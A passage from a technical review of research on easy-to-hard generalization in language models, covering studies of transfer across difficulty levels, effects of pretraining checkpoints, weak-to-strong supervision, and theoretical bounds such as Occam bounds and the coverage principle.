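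However, the scales aren't completely unrelated. Hase and colleagues found that Llama-2-70b did worse on questions that were harder by nearly every human measure. Ding and colleagues also found narrow transfer on a human scale. They graded competition mathematics problems by the percentage of students who had solved each one, then divided the training problems into seven groups by difficulty. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on each group separately, and once on a random mixture of the same size. Relative to the model trained on the mixture, the other models did best on test problems about as hard as their training problems. The same was true for GSM8K, where the difficulty scores came from models. For chess puzzles, which they gave to small GPT-2 models already trained on chess games, the benefit extended over a wider range of difficulty.

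Those results suggest that the difficulty scale can't be the whole explanation. They don't show that training did harm, because the comparison was with a model trained on mixed problems rather than an untrained one.

The models also differed. Most of the Llama-2 models that Hase and colleagues used had no instruction tuning, so a few examples could teach them how to respond to a question at all. Kordi and colleagues' models could already do this, so fine-tuning had less room to improve them and was perhaps more likely to harm them. As happened with the MATH solutions, fine-tuning can damage an instruction-tuned model even when the answers are correct.

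Kordi and colleagues also trained their models more heavily than Hase and colleagues did. When Hase and colleagues fine-tuned a model, they usually made only about 12 updates to a small number of added weights. Kordi and colleagues updated every weight, and their reported batch size implies about 73 updates on an ARC level and 750 on an MMLU-Pro level.

Finally, the two studies report different quantities. Suppose a model gets 60% of hard questions right with no training, 61% after training on hard examples and 60.9% after training on easy ones. The SGR is 0.9/1, or 90%, which makes easy supervision look successful. Kordi and colleagues would report the same result as a gain of 0.9 points, which looks negligible. The tiny changes on ARC could therefore be compatible with a high SGR. Their experiment can't give the exact SGR because they trained on every question at a level, so they have no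 result for a model tested on new questions from its own level.

This can't explain the scores that fell below the zero-shot baseline. If easy training had lowered accuracy in the invented example to 58%, the SGR would be −200%, far from the values Hase and colleagues usually found. The losses must come from the difficulty scale, the models or the training. One simple possibility is that fine-tuning reduced accuracy somewhat at every level, but a gain near the training level outweighed the loss there. Accuracy would then fall at levels much easier or much harder than the training level.

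The grading method could also produce them. A question is hard on this scale when most models choose a wrong answer, so the hardest multiple-choice questions are probably those with an especially tempting wrong option. Training on them would reward a model for avoiding the option it would otherwise rate most likely, which would lower its accuracy on easy questions. Training on the easiest questions would reward it for choosing that option. Kordi and colleagues didn't test either explanation. Someone could do so by training the same model, both lightly and heavily, on one set of questions that has both human and model difficulty grades.

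### Studies in which hard examples teach more

Kordi and colleagues found no general advantage for hard training data, but several other studies found one. Fu, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Complexity-Based Prompting for Multi-Step Reasoning*, compared prompts that each contained eight worked problems. One prompt for GSM8K used the training problems with the longest solutions, which averaged nine steps, and another used a random selection, which averaged 2.8. A version of GPT-3 solved 55.4% of the test problems with the long solutions and 49.7% with the random selection. Codex, a related model trained on code, solved 66.6% and 60.4%, respectively.

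Examples with longer solutions also make the prompt longer, which might help by itself. To check this, Fu and colleagues compared eight examples of nine steps with 24 examples of three steps, so that both prompts contained 72 steps. They concluded that the number of steps in each example mattered most. On an easier set of arithmetic problems, however, Codex solved fewer problems with the most complex examples (95.8%) than with random ones (97.3%).

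Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems if They Can Solve Harder Ones?*, looked at transfer in the other direction, from hard questions to easy ones. They wrote pairs of questions in which the hard one requires everything the easy one does and more. For example, the easy question asks how many bedrooms there are in two houses with three bedrooms each, and the hard one asks how many windows there are if each bedroom has two. Their consistency score is the probability that a model gets the easy question right, given that it got the hard one right. GPT-4 Turbo scored highest, at 92.2%, so even the best model sometimes got the hard question right and the easy one wrong.

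They then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 2,500 GSM8K problems, varying the share of hard ones. Consistency generally rose with that share, but a mixture of 80% hard and 20% easy problems produced higher consistency than hard problems alone. Hard examples in the prompt also produced higher consistency than easy ones. This supports the idea that models learn from hard examples what they need to answer easy questions, but consistency doesn't measure accuracy, and a model could become more consistent while solving fewer hard problems.

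The largest advantage for hard examples comes from reinforcement learning. In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) had each model attempt every GSM8K training problem five times. They then trained it on the 10% of problems it failed most often, the 10% it solved most often, 10% from the middle, or a random 10%. The table gives the percentage-point gain in accuracy on the ordinary test set.

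| Model | Easiest | Middle | Random | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 36.2 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 39.4 | 40.3 |

The reason seems to be the training algorithm, GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and training favors those that score above the group's average. If all the answers are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem. Pikus and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B's answers to the easiest problems differed in score in fewer than 4% of training steps, compared with 34% for the hardest problems. Llama-3.1-8B started out much weaker at GSM8K. Its answers to even the easiest problems differed in score in 21% of steps, and it gained almost as much from training on them as on the hardest.

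Sun, Yu and colleagues' model got worse after reinforcement learning on hard problems alone, but it could solve only about one in eight of those competition problems. The hardest tenth of a set of grade-school problems is much easier for a newer model than the competition problems were for theirs. Both results make sense if reinforcement learning works best on problems that a model sometimes solves. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) takes problems that a model fails on every attempt and rewrites them in simpler forms. This made up to 18.9% of the hard training problems solvable, compared with 1–4% for earlier methods.

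None of this shows that easy labels are useless for hard questions, because the test scores of Fu, Pikus and their colleagues cover problems of every difficulty. Pikus and colleagues also tried a much harder test, 15 questions from the 2025 AIME competition. Qwen3-4B solved six of them (40%) after training on the hardest problems and five (33%) after training on the easiest.

### More steps and new combinations of skills

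When difficulty means the size of a problem, pretrained models can fail much as small networks trained from scratch do. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, with numbers of up to four digits and a limit on their combined size. The model was almost perfect on new problems within that range, but its accuracy dropped sharply outside it. Training the model on complete worked solutions, so that it wrote out each step, didn't help, and neither did training for much longer, in a run that cost $50,000. Logic puzzles and a task about choosing numbers from a list gave similar results.

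Dziri and colleagues argue that the model was matching pieces of calculations it had seen rather than learning to multiply. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and the first digit is closely related to their first digits. The researchers measured how much each part of the input reveals about each part of the answer, predicted from this that the model would learn patterns like these, and found that it did. Such patterns let the model get parts of a product right without carrying out the multiplication.

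In a later study, *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning instead. They built 40 programs that generate mathematics problems at several levels of complexity. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO on about 1,000 problems from the two lowest levels, then tested it on more complex problems of the same type. On logic puzzles, accuracy rose by 61 percentage points at the training levels and by 53 points above them. On geometry problems, the gains were 31 and 8 points. Training on finding greatest common divisors raised accuracy at the third level only from 6% to 10%. At the fifth level, accuracy stayed at 3%, even when the training data included levels 1 to 4.

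Combining skills was harder still. The model learned pairs of skills separately, such as finding common divisors and finding polynomial roots, and then had to use both in one problem. In most cases it improved a lot on the separate skills, but by only about 6 points or less on problems that combined them. Training on easy problems may thus not be enough for a hard problem, even if the model has learned every skill the problem requires.

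The last test used problems that look like the training problems but for which the familiar method fails or becomes impractical. Accuracy on them was often 0% after training. Most of these results are uninformative, because the model had also done badly before training. The exception was a problem about matrix rank, where the model solved 70% of the unfamiliar version before training. Training on the familiar version lowered this by 30 points while raising accuracy on the familiar version by 56. Sun, Hu and colleagues suggest that training reinforced a method that didn't suit the new problems. This is the second case in which training pushed a model below its zero-shot baseline, and the difficulty scale can't explain this one.

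### The theories' record

Shift theory predicts the main result of Kordi and colleagues better than its rivals do, because its looser form fits scores declining as the difficulty gap widens in either direction. But it doesn't predict how steep the decline will be, or that scores will fall below the zero-shot baseline, since the bound has no term for how well the model did before training.

The distance between levels may also be hard to measure. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* found that numerical representations of questions from different difficulty levels were mixed together. If the same is true of the ten levels here, a classifier could hardly tell them apart, and the usual estimate of divergence, which nobody has calculated for these levels, would be too small to explain the losses.

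The evidence is mixed on simplicity theory's claim that hard examples teach more. Yang and colleagues support it for transfer from hard to easy examples, but Kordi and colleagues found that such transfer is limited and sometimes negative. Fu and colleagues found hard examples more useful in prompts. Hard examples also had a large advantage in reinforcement learning, but this is weak evidence for the claim because it has a different explanation. The easiest problems gave the models almost nothing to learn from.

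Results from pretrained models partly support the theory's central claim about shortcuts. GPT-3 learned the digit patterns that Dziri and colleagues had predicted. The matrix rank result looks like a method that stopped working, but it is only one case.

The multiplication results agree with extrapolation theory, which gives no guarantee even for adding numbers of any length. The failure with written steps is less clear, because nobody has established whether those steps have a short program. The theory doesn't explain partial success, such as a gain of 53 points on harder logic puzzles and 8 on harder geometry. It also doesn't apply to difficulty levels defined by how often models fail, unless those levels also track the number of steps. The prediction about learners that start from scratch with a few dozen easy labels remains untested.

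## Studies that vary or track pretraining itself

Easy examples seem to have become more useful as pretraining has grown. In a 2020 study cited by Hase and colleagues, BERT did better with hard examples than with easy ones. In their own experiments on science questions, Llama-2-70b, a far larger model pretrained on far more text, gained about as much from easy examples as from hard ones. But the 2020 study also used different questions and measured difficulty by how poorly models did on them rather than by school grade, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

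A better test would change only the pretraining. Some researchers have approached this by training small models from scratch on data they control completely. Others have compared checkpoints, which are copies of a single model saved at different points during pretraining.

### Practice on related tasks

In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network can handle longer inputs on one task when it has seen inputs of that length only on another. They trained small transformers from scratch to add numbers of up to 16 digits, written in reverse. Networks trained only on this task failed on longer numbers. Other networks were also trained on two simpler tasks with numbers of up to 32 digits: adding each pair of digits without carrying, and marking where carries occur. Some of these networks could then add numbers of up to about 32 digits, but accuracy stayed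 low beyond that length.

When the second task was to copy the first of the two numbers, practice on long inputs didn't make the networks better at long sums. Success therefore required practice at the greater length on a task that shares part of its procedure with addition. Networks that transferred well also tended to use the same attention heads (the parts of a transformer that collect information from other positions) for both tasks. However, when five networks were trained on the same data from different starting weights, only some succeeded.

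Pretraining on ordinary text might provide this kind of practice for many tasks. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints of SmolLM-360M, a small language model from Hugging Face, on reversed addition and on finding the shortest path through a maze. Models fine-tuned from later checkpoints did better on longer sums and larger mazes. The model had almost no success at reversed addition before fine-tuning, and the mazes used symbols it had never seen, so it is unlikely to have remembered the test problems. But its pretraining text included prose and computer code, which presumably contained plenty of arithmetic and search procedures, and nobody removed that material to see whether the improvement would disappear.

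### Pretraining on known word problems

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled all of the pretraining text. They trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens of computer-generated word problems with worked solutions. They set each problem's number of arithmetic operations and its setting, such as animals in zoos or schools in cities, so the same calculation could appear in different settings. After pretraining, they trained the models on new problems with reinforcement learning. The main measure was pass@128, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 128 attempts. An attempt counted only if every step and the answer were correct.

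One experiment tested whether a model could transfer its skills to a setting it had hardly seen. The pretraining text consisted of zoo problems with 2 to 20 operations, plus a varying share of school problems with only two operations. Reinforcement learning then used about 200,000 problems with up to 20 operations, half of them about schools. The models failed to transfer to the school setting when school problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining text, but at 1% they learned to solve even school problems with 20 operations. Solving hard school problems therefore required simple school problems in pretraining, but not hard ones. Even 1% is a substantial amount of text, since it amounts to 100 million of 10 billion tokens.

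The school problems' difficulty also mattered. In another experiment, they again made up 0.1% of the pretraining text but had up to 20 operations. The models transferred to the school setting even when reinforcement learning used only zoo problems.

The failures at 0% and 0.1% may be due more to reinforcement learning than to a limit on generalization. A model that never solves a school problem never gets a reward for one, and rewards didn't rise in the runs with minimal exposure. Fine-tuning on written solutions might have taught the new setting without earlier exposure.

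A second set of experiments varied the number of operations. After pretraining on problems with 2 to 10 operations, the models could sometimes solve problems with 11 to 14 but almost never those with 15 to 20. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 on both harder ranges. The gain on problems with 15 to 20 operations is easy-to-hard generalization, since no stage of training included problems that long. But the rewards depended on correct answers to problems beyond the pretraining range. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training on problems the model has already mastered makes it more consistent without adding new abilities, and that training on problems far beyond its reach doesn't help.

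They also varied the share of pretraining text from the top of the pretraining range. A larger share improved results on harder problems both before and after reinforcement learning. The gain from reinforcement learning was largest when this share was 20%, at more than 22 percentage points on problems with 15 to 20 operations. With a larger share, the pretrained model was already better and had less to gain.

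Before reinforcement learning, some developers add a stage called mid-training, which continues next-token prediction on a narrower selection of text. In this study, the selection was mostly worked solutions with 11 to 14 operations, slightly beyond the models' range. With the same amount of computation, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points on the hardest problems.

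### When weak labels start to work

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, followed two language models through pretraining. They took 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, and trained each one on labels from a model with about a billion parameters to judge which responses were more helpful or less harmful. The earliest checkpoints, including roughly the first 15 of Pythia, did poorly. Later checkpoints became more accurate than the model that supplied the labels, after which their accuracy fluctuated without much further improvement. Although the study tests weak-to-strong training rather than easy-only supervision, it shows that labels that are useless to a model at one stage of pretraining can be useful at another.

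These results closely tracked the accuracy of linear probes, which explained about 90% of the variation between Pythia checkpoints on one dataset. Part of this agreement must come from the method, because the models that learned from weak labels were also linear classifiers on frozen activations. The two measurements therefore differ mainly in the source of their labels.

Burns and colleagues had earlier continued next-token training on the text of ChatGPT conversations before giving the model labels, without revealing which responses people preferred. This improved the performance gap recovered by roughly 10–20%, even when the comparison model trained on correct labels had received the same extra training. Training on relevant text thus made weak labels more useful, although some of the responses came from people or stronger models and could have revealed some of what a good response looks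 like.

### Sudden switches during pretraining

All of these results suggest that a model generalizes better the longer it trains. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, found a much less orderly pattern. They tested OLMo3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 and 70 billion) because their developers had released the training data and checkpoints. All four models were trained on at least nine times as much text as a standard rule recommends for their size.

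The study used six tests in which a model gives different answers depending on whether it follows a superficial pattern or does the intended task.

| Test | Examples in the prompt | Question | Superficial answer | Intended answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | Favorable reviews labeled negative, and the reverse | Label a new favorable review | Positive | Negative |
| Repeated answers | Algebra problems that all have the answer 83 | A problem with a different answer | 83 | 16 |
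| Successive answers | 32 arithmetic problems with the answers 1, 2, 3 and so on | 68 − 62 | 33 | 6 |
| Truth or plausibility | Obviously true or false claims | Is silver a better conductor than copper? | No | Yes |
| Intuitive answers | None | A bat and ball cost $1.10 and the bat costs $1 more. What does the ball cost? | $0.10 | $0.05 |
| Hidden identity | 90 to 102 general facts about a historical figure | Who is the figure's doctor? | No fixed answer | The real doctor |

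On the arithmetic test with successive answers, OLMo3-32B scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. It lost and regained the intended behavior while training on only about 2% more text. Similar switches occurred in both model families and on all six tests. From 2 trillion tokens onward, OLMo3-32B could name Hitler from the general facts about 90% of the time, but its accuracy on further questions about him swung between 20% and 95% at neighboring checkpoints. That swing is less impressive than it looks, because the test had only five questions per person, each answered 200 times.

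Wen and colleagues checked several ordinary explanations for the swings. Scores on ten standard datasets stayed stable, so the models weren't getting better and worse at everything. The probability of the correct answer also jumped, so the swings didn't come from scoring each answer as right or wrong. A single further training step barely changed the answers, even with a high learning rate. Averaging the weights of five consecutive checkpoints reduced the switches but didn't remove them.

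They favor the explanation that a model has limited capacity, so general methods compete with superficial ones learned earlier, and the most recent training text determines which prevails. They tested this by continuing to train one OLMo3-32B checkpoint on selected parts of its original data. The model kept following the pattern when the data was chosen to favor the pattern, kept doing the arithmetic when the data was chosen to favor that, and kept switching between the two when the data was chosen at random. This is evidence that the data plays a role, but the experiment was preliminary, used a single test, and didn't measure competition inside the network.

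Larger models followed the superficial pattern less often. On a letter-counting test, OLMo3-7B stayed near 0% throughout pretraining, while the 32B model often succeeded. But a checkpoint that generalizes well on one dataset may do badly on another. Even on two sets of film reviews, both with flipped labels, scores correlated at only 0.43 across checkpoints.

The switches also seem to affect later training. Wen and colleagues took two OLMo3-32B checkpoints, one from 4.5 trillion tokens that did well on their tests and one from 4.9 trillion that did badly, and gave both the same mathematical training. The first then answered 36.3% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA correctly and the second 29.8%, where random guessing would give 25%. The first also scored higher than the final checkpoints of pretraining and mid-training when they were given the same training. This is weak evidence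 at best, because GPQA has only a few hundred questions and the two checkpoints were hand-picked. It also concerns transfer from mathematics to science, not from easy to hard questions. Still, it suggests that the same supervision can affect two versions of one model differently, and that the version with more pretraining isn't always better.

### Truth or what sounds true

The test with surprising claims comes closest to easy-only supervision. All the examples in the prompt are obvious, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. The test questions cover 287 surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year, and 277 common misconceptions, such as the belief that frogs are reptiles. The prompt contains eight examples when the questions are about surprising truths and 100 when they are about misconceptions.

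The easy examples fit two rules. A model could answer "true" when a claim is true or when it sounds true, and only the harder questions can distinguish these rules. The earlier experiments on pretrained models lacked an easy set like this, with a known shortcut that fails on the hard set. Someone who labels only what they are sure of faces the same problem if the questions they can't answer are the ones where the two rules give different answers.

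OLMo3 and Apertus tended to answer according to the truth at some checkpoints and according to what sounded true at others. Further pretraining didn't steadily improve their ability to tell the two apart.

These results complicate the hypothesis that easy data brings out a representation of truth that also works for hard questions. If it reliably did, a few obvious claims should have been enough at any checkpoint that had learned the relevant facts. The results suggest that a model can have at least two representations that fit the examples, truth and plausibility, and that which one the examples bring out depends partly on the state of the network. At some checkpoints, obvious examples led to good answers about surprising claims, but the results don't show how to identify those checkpoints without an answer key.

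Burns and colleagues found another reason to doubt that correct answers can always be read from a model's existing activations. On a group of language tasks, linear probes trained on correct labels averaged 72% accuracy, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning. When they first fine-tuned the model on weak labels and then trained a probe on correct labels, accuracy was 78%. The fine-tuning apparently changed the activations to make correct answers easier to find, rather than only selecting a representation that was already there.

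The truth test also has weaknesses. A model may reject a surprising truth because it never learned the fact, but that wouldn't explain why accuracy falls and later recovers. A change in how readily the model says "true" could explain that pattern better. The right answer is "true" for every surprising truth and "false" for every misconception, so such a change would raise accuracy on one set and lower it on the other, even if the model's criterion for truth stayed the same. None of the prompts used surprising claims as examples, so the test can't show whether harder examples would have taught the right rule more reliably.

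### Remembered questions and human answers

Good results on hard benchmark questions have two less interesting explanations. One is contamination, meaning the pretraining text included the test questions and their answers. Easy and hard examples might then work equally well without any generalization, because both prompt the model to repeat memorized answers.

The other explanation, which Burns and colleagues call pretraining leakage, is that the pretraining text may already show how competent people answer similar questions, in forums for example, even if it doesn't include the test itself. They consider it highly likely that GPT-4's pretraining data included simple science questions like those in one of their tests. A model that surpasses people would have to give answers that nobody has written down, and those may be harder to elicit. If so, results on questions that people can already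 answer would be too optimistic.

Burns and colleagues conjecture that leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning, because a prompt works best when it resembles text to which the model assigns high probability. If they are right, the finding that third-grade examples help with college questions is especially vulnerable to leakage, since the clearest figures for it came from prompting.

The designs differ in which of these explanations they can exclude.

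| Design | Could the model remember the test? | Could it have read human solutions to similar problems? |
|---|---|---|
| Finished models on public benchmarks | Yes | Yes |
| Finished models on questions written later | No | Yes |
| SmolLM on reversed sums and mazes | Very unlikely | Yes, at least to related problems |
| OLMo3 and Apertus on surprising claims | Possibly, but this wouldn't explain the switches | Yes |
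| Generated problems with up to 10 operations | No exact copies | It read generated solutions to similar problems |
| Generated problems with 15 or 16 operations, after training on at most 14 | No | No |

The last row is the strongest evidence that generalization can go beyond solutions the model was trained on. Zhang and colleagues knew all of their models' training data, and none of it contained a problem as long as the ones in that row. For the shorter problems, they removed exact duplicates, but a test problem could still have the same structure as a training problem with different numbers. But longer problems of this kind only combine more of the same arithmetic operations, while a hard science question may require an idea that doesn't appear in any easier question.

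Burns and colleagues also tried to exclude leakage with an experiment on images. The strong model was pretrained with DINO, a method that uses only unlabeled images, and the weak labels came from AlexNet, a much older image classifier. The strong model became considerably more accurate than AlexNet, which shows that weak labels can bring out categories the model hadn't learned from text or labels. But people can recognize the objects in these pictures, and AlexNet labeled images of every difficulty, so the experiment doesn't show that easy labels alone can bring out knowledge that people lack.

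### Elicitation and the theories

These studies make the elicitation hypothesis easier to test, because researchers can measure or set what a model has learned before testing it on hard questions. The school problems fit the hypothesis well, since training succeeded where the model had learned the basic skill in pretraining and failed where it hadn't. The longer zoo and school problems fit less well, because reinforcement learning produced correct solutions that the pretrained model almost never found in 128 attempts. That looks more like building a new ability from existing parts than bringing out an old one. The truth test also shows that easy examples may bring out something other than the relevant knowledge, even when a model has it.

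The six tests by Wen and colleagues are the most direct evidence so far on simplicity theory from large pretrained models. They contradict the claim that a learner always adopts a shortcut when the examples allow one. "Add one to the last answer" is about as simple as a rule can be, yet OLMo3-32B went from not using it to using it and back again within a short stretch of pretraining. A fixed measure of simplicity can't explain this, because neither the rules nor the examples changed. The theory could still hold if simplicity depends on what the network can currently compute most easily, but then someone would have to measure that in advance. Wen and colleagues tried several measures of complexity based on activations and gradients. The best correlations with generalization averaged 0.35 to 0.56, while choosing the best layer of a random measure gave 0.4. Checkpoints that generalized well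 could score either high or low.

Extrapolation theory bases its prediction for each task on whether that task has a short program of its own. It therefore doesn't explain why networks could add longer numbers after practicing a related task, or why later SmolLM checkpoints handled larger mazes. Improvement on the word problems was again gradual, whereas the theory predicts only success or failure.

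The school problems give some support to the looser form of shift theory, if pretraining text counts as training data, because adding a little text from the new setting made transfer possible. But this form of the theory doesn't predict that 1% would be enough and 0.1% too little. It also can't explain the switches in OLMo3-32B, since the distance between the examples and the questions was the same at every checkpoint.

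None of the studies compared hard-to-easy with easy-to-hard transfer in a way that would test whether models learn more from hard examples. None gave an untrained network a few dozen easy labels and then tested it on college questions, either. The closest evidence agrees with the prediction that this would fail. The earliest Pythia checkpoints learned little from weak labels, and a model whose pretraining data didn't cover the school setting couldn't learn it from about 100,000 practice problems.

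## Theories written for pretrained models, and whether small-model theory still matters

Theories about networks that start with random weights have no obvious way to account for pretraining, so some theorists have started from the pretrained model and asked what a few labels can add to it. One approach is to keep the Occam bound but change how it measures the length of a rule.

### When pretraining makes a complicated rule short

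The Occam bound allows any language for writing rules, as long as someone fixes the language before seeing the labels. A pretrained model can play that part. Suppose pretraining has left a model with about a thousand ready-made ways of answering multiple-choice questions. It might pick the option that is true, the one that sounds most plausible, the longest one, or the one that shares the most words with the question. Specifying one of 1,024 ways takes 10 bits, even if that way draws on everything the model has read about physics. With 160 labeled questions, an accepted risk of δ = 0.05 and no mistakes in training, the bound's added term is:

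√((10 ln 2 + ln(1/0.05)) / 320) ≈ 0.18

The bound now guarantees an error of at most 18% on new questions of the same kind, compared with 147% for a rule of 1,000 bits.

The same assumption explains why so few labels can be enough. Suppose that each of the 1,023 wrong ways has at most a 50% chance of getting any given training question right. A particular wrong way then has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of getting 20 questions right, and the chance that any of them does is at most about 0.1%. Twenty labels would therefore almost certainly identify the right way without teaching the model any physics. This is a numerical example of the elicitation hypothesis, and the 10 bits it assumes are invented.

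Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023) calculated a bound of this kind from real data in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*. They used CLIP, a pretrained model that matches images with text. To classify pictures with CLIP, a person or a search program writes a short description of each category, and CLIP picks the description that best fits each picture. The descriptions are the learned rule. CLIP has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so encoding a description takes 15.6 bits per token if all tokens are treated alike. Akinwande and colleagues instead based the number of bits on the probability a language model gives each token. A token with a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits, and an unlikely one takes many more, so natural phrases need fewer bits.

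For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the bound guaranteed an error of at most 32%, within 6 percentage points of the actual error. Earlier bounds that also set their prior without using the data guaranteed no better than 93% error. This is strong evidence that a prior from pretraining can make an uninformative bound useful.

But ImageNet has more than a million labeled training pictures, and the advantage shrinks with fewer labels. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) points out that bounds for prompts can be vacuous when the training set is small and the prior is uninformative. Even an informative prior may not be enough. With only ten labels, as in most of Hase and colleagues' prompts, a 10-bit rule has an added term of 0.70, hardly better than the 75% error of random guessing.

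A more recent result suggests how short a rule for solving word problems can be. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) brought a Qwen2.5 model with about 8 billion parameters to 91% on GSM8K by training only 13 numbers, stored in 26 bytes (208 bits). With the roughly 7,500 problems in GSM8K's training set, the Occam formula would add about 10 percentage points to the training error, so the guarantee would be informative.

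But Morris and colleagues got this result only with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times as large to do equally well. Even at 100 times the size, the added term would be about 98 points. Most experiments with easy labels used supervised fine-tuning or prompts, so the result gives no guarantee for them.

Like the original, none of these bounds covers harder questions. If two of the thousand ways, such as picking the true option and picking the plausible one, both get every easy question right, more easy labels wouldn't distinguish them. The bound also fails if the pretraining text included the labeled questions and their answers, because the language for writing rules would then depend on the labels.

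### The coverage principle

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) don't measure the length of rules at all in *The Coverage Principle*. They ask how much probability a pretrained model gives to good responses, and define the "coverage profile" as:

Cov_N(π‖π̂) = P[ π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N ]

Here x is a random question and y is a complete response drawn from π, a reference distribution that can represent the pretraining data or an expert at the task. The pretrained model is π̂. The formula gives the share of reference responses that are at least N times less likely under the model than under the reference, so a lower value means better coverage. For example, if the reference produces a certain proof half the time and the model produces it once in 1,000 attempts, the ratio is 500. The proof then counts toward this share when N is 100 but not when N is 1,000.

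The number N comes from best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N responses and a checker picks the best. With a perfect checker, the method succeeds if at least one response is correct. If each response has a 0.01 probability of being correct, 100 samples include a correct one 63% of the time, since 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63. If the probability is 0.000001, 100 samples include a correct one only about 0.01% of the time, and reaching 63% would take a million samples. Chen and colleagues prove that the method's shortfall from an expert's performance is roughly proportional to the coverage profile measured against that expert, so good coverage is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to work.

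They also present coverage as necessary and sufficient for post-training (the training that follows pretraining) in general, but their proof doesn't extend that far. For reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO, they say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary, and that this is less well understood.

Later work supports the claim of necessity. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) compares versions of a model that started with different chances of producing a target, such as a particular quotation or the solution to one AIME problem. Training stalled when the model was rewarded only for complete success and almost never succeeded at the start. The failures Zhang and colleagues saw with school problems fit this pattern.

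Good coverage doesn't seem to be sufficient for reinforcement learning, though. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves that under REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, a model's coverage can become exponentially worse during training, which makes learning exponentially slow. This can happen even with a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, but the proof doesn't establish how often it does.

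### Why coverage can be good when the average loss is not

Developers usually judge pretraining by cross-entropy, the average of −ln(probability) over the text the model has to predict. The KL divergence is the gap between a model's cross-entropy and the best possible value. It adds up over the tokens of a response, so it tends to grow with length. Chen and colleagues show that the coverage profile is at most KL/ln(N/e). If this were the best available bound, keeping the coverage profile below ε would take about exp(KL/ε) samples. A model whose cross-entropy is 0.01 per token above the best possible value has a KL divergence of 10 on solutions of 1,000 tokens, so a coverage profile of at most 0.1 would require e^100 samples, or more than 10^43.

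Best-of-N sampling works with far fewer samples than this. To see why, suppose one response in 1,000 is of a rare kind, and a training set of 500 responses happens to contain none. A model that fits this set exactly gives the rare kind a probability of zero. Its KL divergence is infinite, because the ratio inside the logarithm is infinite. But coverage counts each missed response once, no matter how badly the model misses it, and this model misses only 0.1% of responses, so its coverage profile is 0.001.

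The general proof uses the way pretraining scores models. If a model gives a training response N times too little probability, it loses ln N on that response compared with the true distribution. Pretraining looks for the model with the best total score, so the winner can't lose this much on many training responses. A model with poor coverage in general would very probably do so. The resulting theorem is, up to constant factors:

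Cov_N ≲ (1/ln N) · (fine complexity / n) + (coarse complexity / n)

The number of training sequences is n. Each complexity is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable models that training could choose. The fine one counts small differences between models, while the coarse one counts only differences of about ln N in log-probability. (The full theorem also has small terms for approximation error and the risk of an unlucky sample.) Neither part explicitly contains the response length, and both fall or stay the same as N grows. In this sense, coverage generalizes faster than cross-entropy.

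Chen and colleagues checked this on small models that had to reason about graphs. The KL divergence grew in proportion to response length, while coverage stayed about the same. Coverage was also a better predictor than the KL divergence of how well a model did when allowed many samples. In some runs the KL divergence kept improving while coverage got worse, so a later checkpoint with a better loss could be a worse starting point for post-training.

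The theory assumes that the true distribution is one of the models that training could find, and that the pretraining data already cover the task to some extent. The second assumption, the important one here, is reasonable for high-school algebra but much less so for problems that nobody has solved.

### What this implies for easy labels

Chen and colleagues don't discuss easy-only supervision, so its connection with coverage is an inference. Suppose that training on easy answers multiplies the odds of a correct solution by 100 on every question. A 1% chance of solving a hard question then rises to about 50%, but a one-in-a-million chance rises only to one in 10,000, so the model still almost never solves it. Easy labels would therefore help on hard questions that the pretrained model can already sometimes solve, and make almost no visible difference on the rest.

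Training that only rewards a model for its own correct answers to hard questions would face the same limit. The SGR could then be close to 100% while accuracy on hard questions stayed very low. Training on written solutions to hard problems, by contrast, shows the model solutions it would almost never produce itself. If the inference is right, easy labels should fall furthest behind hard ones when the hard labels include full solutions and the model's coverage of hard problems is poor. Researchers could test this prediction by measuring coverage before training.

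The weak point is the assumption that the odds rise equally at every difficulty. Easy training might raise them less on hard questions, or lower them, as the losses found by Kordi and colleagues suggest, but it might also raise them more. *TailSFT* (2026) notes that practice on easier prompts can carry over to harder ones, so the initial probability of success determines only how much a model can learn before that happens. A theory of easy-to-hard generalization should predict how far easy training moves the model from its starting point, but coverage describes only the starting point.

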